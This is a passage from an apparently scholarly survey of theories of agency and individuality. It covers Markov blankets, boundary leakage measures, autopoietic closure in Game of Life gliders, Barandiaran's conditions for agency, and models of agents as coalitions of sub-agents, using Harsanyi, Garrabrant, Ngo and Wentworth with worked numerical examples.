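$$\text{Exfil}=\operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \,\big|\, A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

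$I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning $Y$ reduces our uncertainty about $X$, on average, when we already know $Z$. $\operatorname{Agg}$ combines the values for all times, for example by averaging them. Infiltration is zero if the environment affects the system's next state only through the passive boundary, and exfiltration is zero if the viscera affect the outside only through the active boundary.

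Suppose a thermostat's viscera are a single bit of memory, its passive boundary is the temperature reading, and its active boundary is the switch. On one day in ten, damp air gets into the casing and flips the bit. If the thermostat's present state gives no information about whether the air is damp, then learning this removes all uncertainty about tomorrow's bit, and infiltration is about 0.47 bits a day. Better sealing would reduce infiltration to zero. Warmth that escapes from the circuitry into the room without passing through the switch would count as exfiltration.

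Some boundaries have parts that are neither clearly active nor clearly passive. For example, a contract that a company negotiates with its supplier is part of the boundary between them, but neither side mostly controls it.

To spell out condition (d), Critch defines a decision rule as any function that takes the present viscera and boundary and gives probabilities for the next viscera and the next active boundary. The rule ignores the environment, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Its error measures how badly it predicts what the system does, not how well the system chooses. If the error stays small for a period, the boundary stayed fairly intact and the system did nothing that seriously undermined it. A matching rule for the environment fits well only if exfiltration is low and the surroundings remain hospitable, which gives Critch a definition of a niche.

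An organism can also open its boundary without anyone violating it. Critch imagines two paramecia that exchange DNA. A lot crosses both boundaries, but each paramecium opens up following its own decision rule. He disagrees with Friston about free energy, because he thinks many organisms settle for good enough and do not minimise anything. In his view, organisms exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers.

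### Agents that move

Demski, whose work on embedded agents came up earlier, has published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that blankets cannot mark the boundaries of agents. It runs as follows:

1. A Markov blanket is a set of nodes in a graph that represents the world, and it separates the nodes on one side from the nodes on the other.
2. In a physical description of the world, each node stands for what happens in one small region of space at one time.
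3. The blanket is the same set of nodes whatever happens, because independence is a property of the whole probability distribution. (If we knew the value of every node, everything would be trivially independent of everything else, and any set would be a blanket.)
4. An agent moves in response to stimuli, so the regions it occupies depend on what it encounters.
5. Therefore no blanket contains the whole agent and nothing else.

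A Markov blanket drawn around fixed places cannot pick out an agent whose movements depend on its surroundings. Suppose a bacterium swims left if the sugar is on the left, and right if it is on the right. A blanket around both places will also contain water, while one around only the left-hand place will not contain the bacterium when the sugar is on the right. This problem does not arise for things that stay still or follow a fixed course, so blankets suit a thermostat screwed to a wall better than a bacterium. The modeller could add a node to the graph for "the bacterium, wherever it is", but that requires identifying the agent first, so the blanket is no longer needed to find it.

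John Wentworth replied that the first premise is too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable that makes two groups of variables independent, including one computed from many nodes, and doesn't have to be a cut through the graph. For example, "the chemical state of the bacterium's surface, wherever the surface is" would qualify. Demski accepted the point and added a note that the argument had relied on an unnecessary assumption.

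This makes the blanket workable again, but two problems remain. Wentworth himself thinks the simplest version of the theory is missing something that specifies where the agent is. Demski doesn't think that calling the surface a blanket presupposes its location, since one can know that skin temperature and the light falling on the skin form part of a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Demski worries instead about causation. The arrows in a graph show which way influence runs, and Critch needs this to tell perceptions from actions. A variable computed from nodes all over the dish has no arrows of its own. Building a coarser graph in which interventions have the same effects as in the detailed one may recover them, but someone would then have to say which coarser graph is right.

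Martin Biehl, who works on formal definitions of agents, met a similar problem in simulated worlds made of cells that change state over time. His candidates for entities are patterns instead of sets of variables. A pattern fixes particular values for particular cells at particular times, so a bacterium that goes left and a bacterium that goes right are two patterns, and neither has to cover the cells of the other. For a pattern to count as an entity, its parts must make one another more probable, however we divide it up:

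$$\log_2\frac{p(\text{whole pattern})}{\prod_i p(\text{part}_i)}>0\quad\text{for every division into parts.}$$

Suppose the bacterium is on the left at noon with probability 0.5, at one o'clock with probability 0.5, and at both times with probability 0.4. If the two events were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. The score for this division is $\log_2(0.4/0.25)$, or about 0.68 bits, so the two parts belong together.

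Patterns solve the problem of movement, but they make it harder to say what the bacterium would have done if the sugar had been elsewhere. We have to compare patterns from different histories and decide that they are the same bacterium, because the score does not determine whether they are.

Beck and Ramstead account for movement with an algorithm that uses data on many small elements over time to label each one as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment. The labels can change from moment to moment, so an object can move or replace its material. The algorithm fits the labels and the laws of motion together, using a Bayesian method that favours the labelling under which the whole system behaves most simply. Beck and Ramstead report that in simple numerical experiments it correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, a simulated cell and the Lorenz attractor,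 a standard example of chaotic motion. The fuse is the most relevant to Eisenstat's argument, because the flame moves along it and is never made of the same material for long.

So an algorithm can find at least some moving things without being told where they are. Beck and Ramstead also want the algorithm's partitions to largely agree with human intuition. That aim is sensible for finding flames, but it doesn't help decide where a company ends, because people's intuitions about that differ.

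### Individuals as carriers of information

The evolutionary theorist David Krakauer and his colleagues drop the requirement that an individual have a screening layer. For them, an individual is something that carries information from its past into its future. Let $X$ be the present state of a candidate system, $E$ the present state of its environment and $X'$ the system's next state. Everything that the present tells us about $X'$ divides into two terms:

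$$I(X';\,X,E)=I(X';X)+I(X';E\mid X)$$

The first term, $I(X';X)$, is how much the system's state predicts about its future, and the second, $I(X';E\mid X)$, is how much the environment adds. Krakauer and his colleagues also use $I(X';X\mid E)$, which is how much the system's state adds if we already know the environment. These quantities correspond to three forms of individuality. An organismal individual has a high $I(X';X)$. A colonial individual has a high $I(X';X\mid E)$, so it may carry forward a lot of information that we can see only by taking its environment into account. In the third form, the environment drives the system, and $I(X';E\mid X)$ is high.

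The differences are easiest to see in one-bit systems. Let $X$ and $E$ be independent fair coins.

| Rule for the next state | $I(X';X)$ | $I(X';E\mid X)$ | $I(X';X\mid E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the system's present state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy the environment's present state | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Be 1 if the two differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, neither coin alone gives any information about the next state, but the two together determine it. This information is called synergistic. A finer decomposition separates it from the information unique to the system, the information unique to the environment, and the information shared by both. $I(X';X)$ is then the system's unique information plus the shared information, and $I(X';X\mid E)$ is the system's unique information plus the synergistic information.

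These measures suit the company well because they allow for degrees and don't require a physical boundary. We can compare the company with and without its freelancers to see which grouping better predicts its own future. But we have to propose the groupings before we can score them.

### The trouble with rocks

A rock has a clear boundary, but hardly anyone thinks it is an agent. Sun and rain affect its interior only through its surface, so the surface is a good candidate for a blanket. Beck and Ramstead show how to derive a policy from the statistics of a blanket, as the probability of each output given past inputs. The rock's policy, in this sense, describes how much heat it gives off after a certain amount of sunshine. If every system with a blanket is a rudimentary agent, so is the rock. Beck and Ramstead avoid this conclusion because they hold that a blanket indicates a possible division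 into two interacting subsystems "and nothing else".

The information measures do not exclude the rock either. Its shape today predicts its shape tomorrow very well, so it carries a lot of information forward in time and counts as an individual. It passes Biehl's test for the same reason, but Biehl treats being an entity as only a first condition for agency and also requires an agent to perceive, act and pursue goals.

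Critch's fourth condition seems meant to exclude rocks, but the mathematics may not exclude them. A decision rule can be any function from the present viscera and boundary to probabilities of what comes next. A rock keeps its shape and warms up when its surface is warm, and such a function can describe this accurately. The rock's boundary also lasts for centuries. We could reply that a rock doesn't decide anything, but then "decision" must mean more than the formula specifies.

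A more promising reply is that the bacterium would soon die if we stopped it from responding to its surroundings, whereas the rock needs no responses to last. But this is a claim about what would happen if we interfered, and Critch's measures of leakage depend on a probability distribution over histories. If nothing in those histories disturbs a soap bubble or a rock, the two may leak equally little, although a touch would destroy only the bubble. We can't tell from statistics gathered in calm conditions which boundaries would survive a disturbance, or which ones, like the bacterium's membrane, last only because the system keeps rebuilding them.

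## Systems that produce and maintain themselves

A bacterium's chemistry produces its membrane, and the membrane keeps that chemistry going by holding the molecules together. In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued that this circular process makes a thing alive, and named it autopoiesis, or self-creation. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer splits the idea into two properties. Self-production means a network of processes makes components whose interactions keep the same network running. Self-individuation means the system builds and maintains its own boundary as part of its operation.

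The organisational account of agency grew out of this idea. On this account, the system makes its own boundary, so nobody has to draw it. The theory includes the system's physical upkeep, because the system would fall apart without it. Since upkeep can fail, the system also has a standard by which it does well or badly.

The central notion is closure. A network of processes is closed if each depends on others in the network and helps make others possible. A closed network can still take in food and get rid of waste.

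### Closure in a glider

Beer has worked on a much simpler example than a cell since *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each either on or off, which all update together. An off cell switches on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise switches off. Under these rules a pattern of five on cells, the glider, travels diagonally across an empty grid. Here is one step, with # for an on cell:

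```
before       after
. # .        . . .
. . #        # . #
# # #        . # #
. . .        . # .
```

Two cells have switched on, two have switched off and three have stayed on. After four steps the original shape reappears one cell further along the diagonal. The glider lasts even though no cell stays part of it for long.

Beer treats each update of a cell as a process. Its conditions are the states of a three-by-three patch of cells, and its product is the new state of the middle cell. That new state is then one of the conditions for the next updates of the cell and its neighbours. A single on cell in an empty grid would switch off at the next update, so none of the glider's five on cells can last without the others. Beer also counts the 17 off cells that touch them as part of the glider, which makes 22 cells in all.

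In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul set out the full network for a glider in any surroundings it can survive, with 352 processes and 5,912 links between them. Of these processes, 32 depend on others but contribute nothing in return. They correspond to waste that the glider sheds as it moves, and lie outside the closure.

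Beer and colleagues then use the network to work out what the glider can survive. Modellers usually set such limits themselves, for example by counting a simulated cell as dead once some chemical falls below a chosen level. Beer and colleagues instead consider every possible arrangement of 78 cells, enough to hold a glider and two layers of surroundings. About 1.44 × 10¹⁷ of these arrangements have a glider in the centre, and in about 1.83 × 10¹⁴ of those, or roughly one in 786, the glider is still there one step later. The cells that matter for survival change from step to step and include some outside the glider.

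The remaining disturbances do not destroy the glider but may alter its form or direction. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* maps its reaction to each. Beer found that, within one step, the surroundings destroy almost all the gliders that occur by chance in a random starting grid. Di Paolo and others call this kind of existence, in which the parts would run down without the organisation they sustain, precariousness.

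Beer first traced the network for a glider in an otherwise empty grid, so he had picked out the glider before he found its closure. Friston also picked his internal particles in advance. Any eight particles would have had a blanket, but most sets of cells would fail the test of closure. The closure test can therefore show that a proposed boundary is wrong.

The Game of Life cannot show the difference between a thing that lasts if left alone, such as a rock, and a thing that has to work to last, because everything in the game has to be renewed at every step. For example, a square of four on cells never changes, because each cell has three on neighbours. Its cells keep one another on, so by this reasoning the square seems to maintain itself just as the glider does.

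### Rocks, tornadoes and cells

Barandiaran draws this distinction in terms of energy. A rock is a conservative structure. Chemical bonds hold it together until something breaks them. A whirlpool or a hurricane is a dissipative structure, which exists only while energy flows through it. His main example is a shallow layer of liquid heated from below. When the heating is strong enough, the liquid starts to circulate in regular cells, which carry heat upwards faster than the still liquid did. The molecules make up this pattern, which in turn governs how they move. When the heating stops, the pattern disappears.

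This excludes the rock from agency, but a tornado is also dissipative, maintains itself for a while and has large effects on its surroundings. Barandiaran does not count it as a full agent, partly because it can do nothing to survive when the weather changes. It also has little organisation in his sense, because its molecules all contribute to the pattern in much the same way. In a network of chemical reactions, one molecule can speed up a reaction while another forms a membrane. Barandiaran does not claim that the line is sharp. A supercell thunderstorm, for instance, has distinct parts and something of an individual history.

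### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues look for conditions that are necessary and jointly sufficient for agency, and they test them on borderline cases:

| Case | Defines its own individuality | Is the active source of the interaction | Interaction meets a norm of its own | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits | no |
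| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food, guided by its metabolism | yes | yes | yes | yes |

They defend the individuality condition with a regress argument. If an agent needed an observer to mark it off from its environment, the observer would also be an agent and would need another observer, and so on. This shows that some agents must mark themselves off, but not that all must, since a person who had made her own boundary could still draw one for a thermostat.

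The second condition, which they call interactional asymmetry, is harder to define. One could say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. One could instead look for statistical evidence that changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings. But a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it have nearly the same interaction with the air and the ground, apart from a split second at the top. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causation:

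$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q$$

$S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetric between agent and environment. The third holds only for some interval $T$, during which the agent's own state changes one of the conditions, $p$. When the diver pushes off the edge with her legs, she changes the interaction from standing on rock to falling freely, even though gravity then pulls her down.

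Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this account is incomplete. The modeller often decides whether a quantity counts as a condition of the interaction or as a variable within it, and a different choice could make the asymmetry disappear. They would like a definition that would identify the agent, its environment and its norms in a simulation with unlabelled variables, but they do not have one yet.

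Their full definition is that a system $S$ is an agent, with respect to a particular coupling with its environment, if and only if:

1. $S$ is an open autonomous system. It is a network in which every process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and each would tend to run down if isolated. The environment consists of the outside processes that affect $S$ and are affected by it, and $S$ needs certain conditions that depend on them.
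2. $S$ modulates the coupling adaptively. It alters the constraints on its interaction with the environment, and the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up $S$.

The first clause determines where the agent ends. A bacterium depends on the sugar around it and uses some of it up, but the sugar does not depend on the bacterium, so it belongs to the environment. A beaver's dam is harder to classify because the beaver relies on the dam, and the dam would decay without the beaver's repairs. This suggests that the upkeep of the dam is part of the beaver. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether features of the environment that depend on an agent in this way are part of the agent.

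### How a norm arises in a protocell

The norms are supposed to follow from the same organisation. Barandiaran illustrates this with a minimal protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell, whose chemistry consists of three reactions:

$$A\to B+W,\qquad B\to C+M,\qquad C+F\to 2A$$

$F$ is food, $W$ is waste, and $M$ is a molecule that joins with others of its kind to form the membrane. If we add up the reactions and cancel whatever appears on both sides, one turn of the cycle comes to

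$$F\to A+W+M.$$

So each food molecule yields one membrane molecule, one waste molecule and one extra $A$, which can replace an $A$ that has been lost.

Suppose the protocell needs at least 800 membrane molecules to enclose its reactions, and that 5% of them decay every minute. The cycle then has to turn at least 40 times a minute to replace them. If only 30 food molecules get in each minute, the membrane shrinks towards 600 molecules and fails once it drops below 800. If food comes in too fast, the protocell may burst. The minimum of 40 follows from the rate of decay and the size of the membrane, not from anyone's choice, and a protocell that falls below it is failing at something its own existence depends on.

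A protocell that only runs this cycle is an individual with norms, but not yet an agent. It becomes one when it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings, for example by changing how easily food and waste cross the membrane according to what the cycle needs.

### The thermostat and the bacterium

The thermostat does not satisfy the first clause, because its sensor and casing did not produce each other and neither would decay faster without the other. It could sit in a drawer for years and still work. It does influence the room, but a cold room threatens the householder's comfort, not the thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system satisfying only norms imposed from outside is not a model of agency, and that an agent must benefit or suffer from its actions in ways that affect its continued activity.

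Their bacterium passes because it makes and repairs itself and changes how its flagella rotate, which moves it to the food it needs to keep doing both. But they require its metabolism to guide its swimming. Two bacteria could both tumble less often as the concentration of sugar rises. In one, the change depends on how well its metabolism is running. In the other, a sugar receptor controls the flagella whatever the state of the metabolism, so it would swim just as readily towards a similar molecule that it could not digest.

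Only the first is a clear case of agency on this account. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the whole acts as an external constraint on the agent. They acknowledge that they have no settled view of adaptive reflexes that work independently of the rest of the organism. A strict answer would exclude much of what we ordinarily regard as animal behaviour.

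### Goals beyond survival

Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, objects that organisms can fail to reach many of their goals without dying. An animal may try to catch an insect and miss, or its body may try to cool itself slightly and fail. If an organism's only norm were to continue existing, Fulda argues, every failure would be fatal.

The definition is less strict than this. An adaptive change only has to help maintain some of the system's processes, and Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms that an agent meets to varying degrees. Correcting a small imbalance now can also prevent a dangerous one later. This accounts for the insect and the temperature, but not for reproduction. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies, and it is hard to see what the journey maintains in the salmon itself.

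Human goals raise a similar problem, since many of them, such as writing a poem, do not serve metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that a self-maintaining network can also consist of patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. A habit lasts because performing it restores the conditions for performing it again, and it fades if the person stops. It can therefore have its own norms. On this view the company could also count as an agent, although whether a group can be autonomous is disputed.

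Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, applies the definition to habits in a simulation. He connects the sensors and motors of a simple simulated robot to a medium that the robot's activity reshapes, so that patterns of sensing and moving can sustain themselves by recurring. He argues that certain structures in the simulation are autonomous individuals and that they can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. To clarify what kind of adaptation this is, he compares it with bacterial swimming that depends on metabolism and bacterial swimming that does not.

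The candidate for agency here is a pattern of behaviour, not the robot, whose body does nothing to maintain itself. Egbert's work makes it more plausible that agency can occur without metabolism. But it is a single simulation, and he judged the pattern by his reading of the definition, not by an automatic test of the kind Barandiaran and colleagues want.

McGann (2020), in *Convergently Emergent*, extends the reply to values that do not belong to any one body. For example, people who pray or chant together coordinate their speech with apparent ease, and he thinks their activity cannot be explained one person at a time.

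Extending the account in this way makes it less clear whose norms apply. A smoker's habit maintains itself well while damaging the metabolism on which it depends. The next cigarette is a success by the habit's norm but a failure by the body's. Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to have several levels of autonomy, some regulating others, but their definition does not rank the levels. It also does not settle whether the smoker has a reason to stop, which is a question about norms that bind reasoners.

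### Organisation or behaviour?

Fulda also compares the organisational account with a rival, the dynamical account, which begins with behaviour. On this account, developed by the philosopher Denis Walsh and others, a goal is a state that a system tends to reach and maintain across a wide range of conditions by varying its responses. For example, a cheetah chasing a gazelle would have turned left if the gazelle had. An amoeba hunting a smaller organism behaves in a similar way, although its body works differently. The dynamical account describes what the two hunts have in common and leaves aside what happens inside the hunters. Fulda likens this to the study of viscosity, in which physicists can describe how honey and water flow without describing their molecules.

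He thinks that a good theory should show both where agency fits among physical causes and what goals explain that causes alone do not. In his view, each account does only one of these. The organisational account explains what an agent physically is, but it reduces purpose to a kind of cause. It is a causal fact that the protocell's cycle must turn 40 times a minute for the membrane to last. Saying that the cheetah turned left in order to catch the gazelle also implies that it would have done something else if catching the gazelle had required it. The dynamical account captures this implication, but it does not specify what sort of physical system can behave in this way or draw a sharp line between agents and other things.

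Fulda proposes to combine them in two stages. We first identify agents by their pattern of behaviour, and then use closure to explain how such behaviour is physically possible, so closure is no longer part of the definition of an agent.

Fulda's proposal makes it harder to exclude a guided missile, which also changes course when its target does. Fulda excludes missiles and thermostats because their designers gave them their goals, whereas an organism's goals are intrinsic to it. But he also holds that a bacterium's goals are intrinsic because they are present in its pattern of interaction with its surroundings, and the missile's goal seems to be present in its pursuit of the target in the same way. The organisational account excludes the missile because the missile's parts do not sustain one another, but Fulda's proposal removes that requirement from the definition.

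Barandiaran nearly combines the two accounts, starting from the other one. He agrees with Walsh that the means in a goal-directed system depend on the goal, so a different goal would have led to different means. He adds that an organism's metabolic organisation makes this true, because it produces the means and selects among them.

Barandiaran compares this selection to a sieve. To predict which particles of flour will get through, we need to know the size of the holes, not the path of every particle. In an organism, the sieve and the flour are the same material. The organisation amplifies some of the small fluctuations among its parts, which then help to rebuild it. He accepts that the whole is nothing more than all the parts in all their relations, but denies that any smaller set of facts about the parts would explain what the organism does. His version lets us explain the bacterium's swimming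 by its goal and still exclude the missile, because chasing the target does nothing to rebuild the missile.

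## Agents made of smaller agents

The norms of a smoker's habit can conflict with those of the smoker's body. The standard model, expected utility maximisation, cannot represent this conflict because it gives an agent only one probability function and one utility function. Other theorists describe an agent as a coalition of sub-agents, parts that have their own goals or beliefs.

The best-known version of this idea is in the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986). Minsky wanted to explain intelligence without assuming intelligent parts, so his smallest agents are very simple processes. When a child builds a tower of blocks, a process called Builder switches on others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Builder only switches on other processes, but together they can build a tower. A competing process, Wrecker, knocks towers down. Both belong to Play,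 which competes with Eat and Sleep. Minsky proposed that the longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker the agent becomes against its own rivals. A long conflict between Builder and Wrecker therefore weakens Play, so Eat can take over and the child leaves the blocks to eat.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie divides a person into present and future selves who negotiate with each other, whereas Minsky's processes compete without negotiating. The economist Thomas Schelling had a similar idea in 1978. *Whose Ally Is Your Agent* (Schrage, 2026) recounts that Schelling saw such selves as players in a real game. For example, a dieter shopping for ice cream in the afternoon has different preferences and information from the same dieter standing at the freezer at midnight.

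Ainslie traces the conflict to the way people discount delayed rewards. He takes the present value of a reward $A$ after a delay $D$ to be roughly

$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD},$$

where $k$ measures impatience. Let $k$ be 1 per day, and suppose ice cream is worth 5 when eaten, while abstaining is worth 9 but pays off a day later. Ten days ahead, the ice cream is worth 5/11, or about 0.45, and abstaining is worth 9/12, or 0.75, so the dieter plans to abstain. At midnight the values are 5 and 4.5, so she eats. If she discounted at a constant percentage per day, her ranking would never reverse.

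She can do better if she treats tonight's choice as a precedent. Suppose she will repeat it on the next two nights. Eating is now worth 5 + 2.5 + 1.67 = 9.17 and abstaining is worth 4.5 + 3 + 2.25 = 9.75, so she abstains. No self can force the later ones to keep the diet. Each has a reason to keep it only while it expects later selves to follow its example, so a single lapse can do a lot of damage by weakening that expectation.

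### Adding up utility functions

If several expected utility maximisers merged into one, what would the new agent want? The economist John Harsanyi answered this in 1955. He assumed that the members and the merged agent all maximise expected utility using the same probabilities. He also assumed that the merged agent is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, and prefers one whenever they all do. It follows that, apart from an arbitrary constant, the merged agent's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs:

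$$U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x),\qquad w_i\ge 0.$$

Since the merged agent is indifferent whenever its members are, the value it assigns to a gamble can depend only on the members' expected utilities. If we toss a coin to decide between two gambles, each member's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two, and the merged agent's must be halfway too. The same reasoning applies to a mixture with any other odds, so the merged agent's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

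Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thinks agents at every scale are coalitions, uses an example to show how restrictive this is. Alice and Bob have ten cakes to divide, and each person's utility is the number of cakes he or she gets. If Alice gets $x$ cakes and her weight is $w$, the merged utility is $wx+(1-w)(10-x)$.

- With $w=0.6$, this equals $4+0.2x$, so Alice gets all ten cakes.
- With $w=0.4$, it equals $6-0.2x$, so Bob gets all ten.
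- With $w=0.5$, it equals 5 however they divide the cakes. If a baker offers one extra crumb on condition that Bob gets everything, the merged agent accepts.

No weight makes the merged agent prefer an even split. Tossing a coin for all the cakes would be fair in advance, but an expected utility maximiser can never prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. The loser would also have a strong incentive to back out.

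A defender of Harsanyi can reply that people with truly linear utilities should welcome the equal weights. Suppose two people's budget buys ten cakes for one of them or twelve for the other, whose cakes are cheaper, and they don't yet know who that will be. If they split the money, each gets five or six cakes, an average of 5.5. If they spend it all on the person whose cakes are cheaper, each gets twelve or none, an average of 6. With diminishing returns, sharing maximizes the weighted sum anyway. Ngo accepts all this but thinks the deal fails under slightly less ideal conditions. Each party gains by misreporting costs, the one who turns out to get nothing will want to defect, and Alice's friends could offer discounts on food that only she may eat. The cake example therefore doesn't refute Harsanyi, but it is better evidence that a weighted sum gives the members no protection once they have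 merged.

### Giving up independence

Garrabrant, whose Cartesian frames came up earlier, rejects one of Harsanyi's assumptions, namely that the merged agent has to maximise expected utility at all. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from four axioms about preferences: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Garrabrant gives up independence, according to which mixing the same third option into two others never changes their ranking:

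$$A\preceq B \iff pC+(1-p)A\ \preceq\ pC+(1-p)B.$$

His example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like far more than either. We can give them these utilities:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Garrabrant's alternative, geometric rationality, in this simple case means multiplying the two expected utilities instead of adding them. If California is out of the question, the product is 2 × 4 = 8 for Boston and 4 × 1 = 4 for Atlanta, so Boston is better. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob gets the job in California, in which case they will take it, and they are choosing a fallback. With Atlanta, Alice expects 2.4 and Bob 8.2, and the product is about 19.7. With Boston, they expect 2 and 8.8,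 and the product is 17.6. The fallback should therefore be Atlanta, because the chance of California already gives Bob a high expected utility. Adding the utilities with equal weights would favour Boston both times.

The usual argument for independence is that a trader can exploit anyone who violates it. When the job falls through, the trader offers to move the couple from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. But they refuse, because they are still following the policy they chose when California was possible.

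Critics answer that "Atlanta after losing the California job" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" are different outcomes, and an ordinary utility function can rank them differently. This works, but if outcomes may include how the choice came about, independence rules out very little. Another criticism is that the couple has a decision procedure, not preferences. Garrabrant asks why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't, and he thinks one person could reasonably balance her own conflicting wants in the same way. He also assumes that Bob can't compensate Alice for moving to Boston. If he could, a side payment might leave them both better off.

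Independence is also controversial for single agents. According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, the standard objection is that independence conflicts with preferences that seem rational, such as those described by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a guaranteed one million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Removing an 89% chance of one million from both options in the first choice gives the second, so holding both preferences violates independence.

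### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo's 2025 proposal, coalitional agency, approaches the problem from two directions. The first starts with expected utility maximisers who want to cooperate. They can't foresee every choice they will face, so he thinks they should bargain over a procedure for making decisions rather than outcomes. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following it, as in "I cut, you choose". The drawback is that a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own, even if every member has both.

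The second direction starts with active inference, the theory of action that goes with Friston's free energy principle. Active inference treats goals as beliefs so rigid that the agent changes the world to fit them. Ngo takes a sub-agent to be a roughly consistent cluster of such beliefs and goals. He objects that the usual ways of combining clusters reward strategic behaviour. Suppose an agent averages two sub-agents' forecasts of rain. One believes the chance is 60% and expects the other to report 20%. If it reports honestly, the average is 40%, but if it reports 100%, the average matches its own belief of 60%.

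He therefore suggests a different mechanism for each job:

- Beliefs come from a prediction market. If a contract that pays 1 when it rains costs 0.40, the sub-agent that believes in a 60% chance expects to make 0.20 on each contract. Its purchases push the price up, but it would expect to lose money by buying above 0.60.
- Plans come from an auction. A plan needs control of many things at once, so sub-agents bid for the right to carry one out and collect the reward. A sub-agent that expects a reward of 8 has no reason to bid more than 8, whereas it could exaggerate freely if the agent just picked the plan with the highest claimed value.
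- Values come from a vote, because no later observation will show whose values were correct. Ngo favours drawing one ballot at random. Suppose two sub-agents with equal votes each value their own favourite at 10 and the other's at 0. Each expects 5, so both gain by switching their votes to a compromise that each values at 7.

Ngo acknowledges a weakness in the voting rule. When voters can bargain, they win larger concessions by starting from extreme positions.

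Ngo's central hypothesis is that ideal bargainers would often settle on something like this combination of mechanisms. The coalition would then have beliefs, given by the market's prices, and goals, given by the votes. He hasn't proved this and calls the work vague and tentative. The best support he cites is Critch's result that when merging agents disagree about the future, they should bet their influence on their predictions, so that those who predict well gain power. This resembles a prediction market, but it is little evidence for auctions or votes.

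### Committees with a veto

*On The Independence Axiom* describes the three axioms other than independence as relatively uncontroversial. But John Wentworth has questioned one of these, completeness, which requires that an agent can compare any two options. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he considers agents that prefer to keep whatever they have, and models them as committees in which every member has a veto.

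Three pizza toppings from his later work show how this happens. John and David share a pizza, and their utilities might be:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| David | 0 | 2 | 1 |

John and David will both trade mushroom for pepperoni, so their committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to mushroom, so the committee has no preference between those two. It has none between anchovy and pepperoni either. But the committee can't be indifferent between both pairs, because then all three toppings would have the same utility, and it would not prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

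Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, provided they never lead in a circle. The number of members needed is the smallest number of utility scales for which one option is preferred to another exactly when it is higher on every scale. Here that number is two. A single person can also be modelled this way. Mandler (2025) notes in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* that one person may find several utility functions reasonable and be unable to choose when the functions conflict. Wentworth's motivating case was a financial market. Its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which outsiders can't see from prices, and the traders will never agree simply to redistribute that wealth.

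Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such committees are, after a discussion with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells that discussion. In *Why Not Subagents* (2023), Wentworth argues that the members can gain by signing a contract. Suppose John and David start with mushroom on 10 evenings and can trade it for anchovy. On another 40 evenings, they start with anchovy and can trade it for pepperoni. They veto every trade, so John's total utility is 10 and David's is 80. If both gave up their vetoes, John's total would rise to 80, but David's would fall to 60.

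A lottery solves this. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/4. On average, the 10 mushroom evenings become anchovy evenings and 10 anchovy evenings become pepperoni evenings, so the expected number of anchovy evenings is still 40. John now expects 20 and David expects 90. If the members keep signing such contracts until there is nothing left to gain, they end up acting as a single utility maximiser.

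The argument has gaps, some of which *Why Not Subagents* acknowledges. It assumes that the members agree about which trades are likely, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that a committee can avoid these losses without completing its preferences if it plans whole sequences of trades. His reply is part of a wider dispute about whether coherence requires completeness.

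### Wholes of the same kind as their parts

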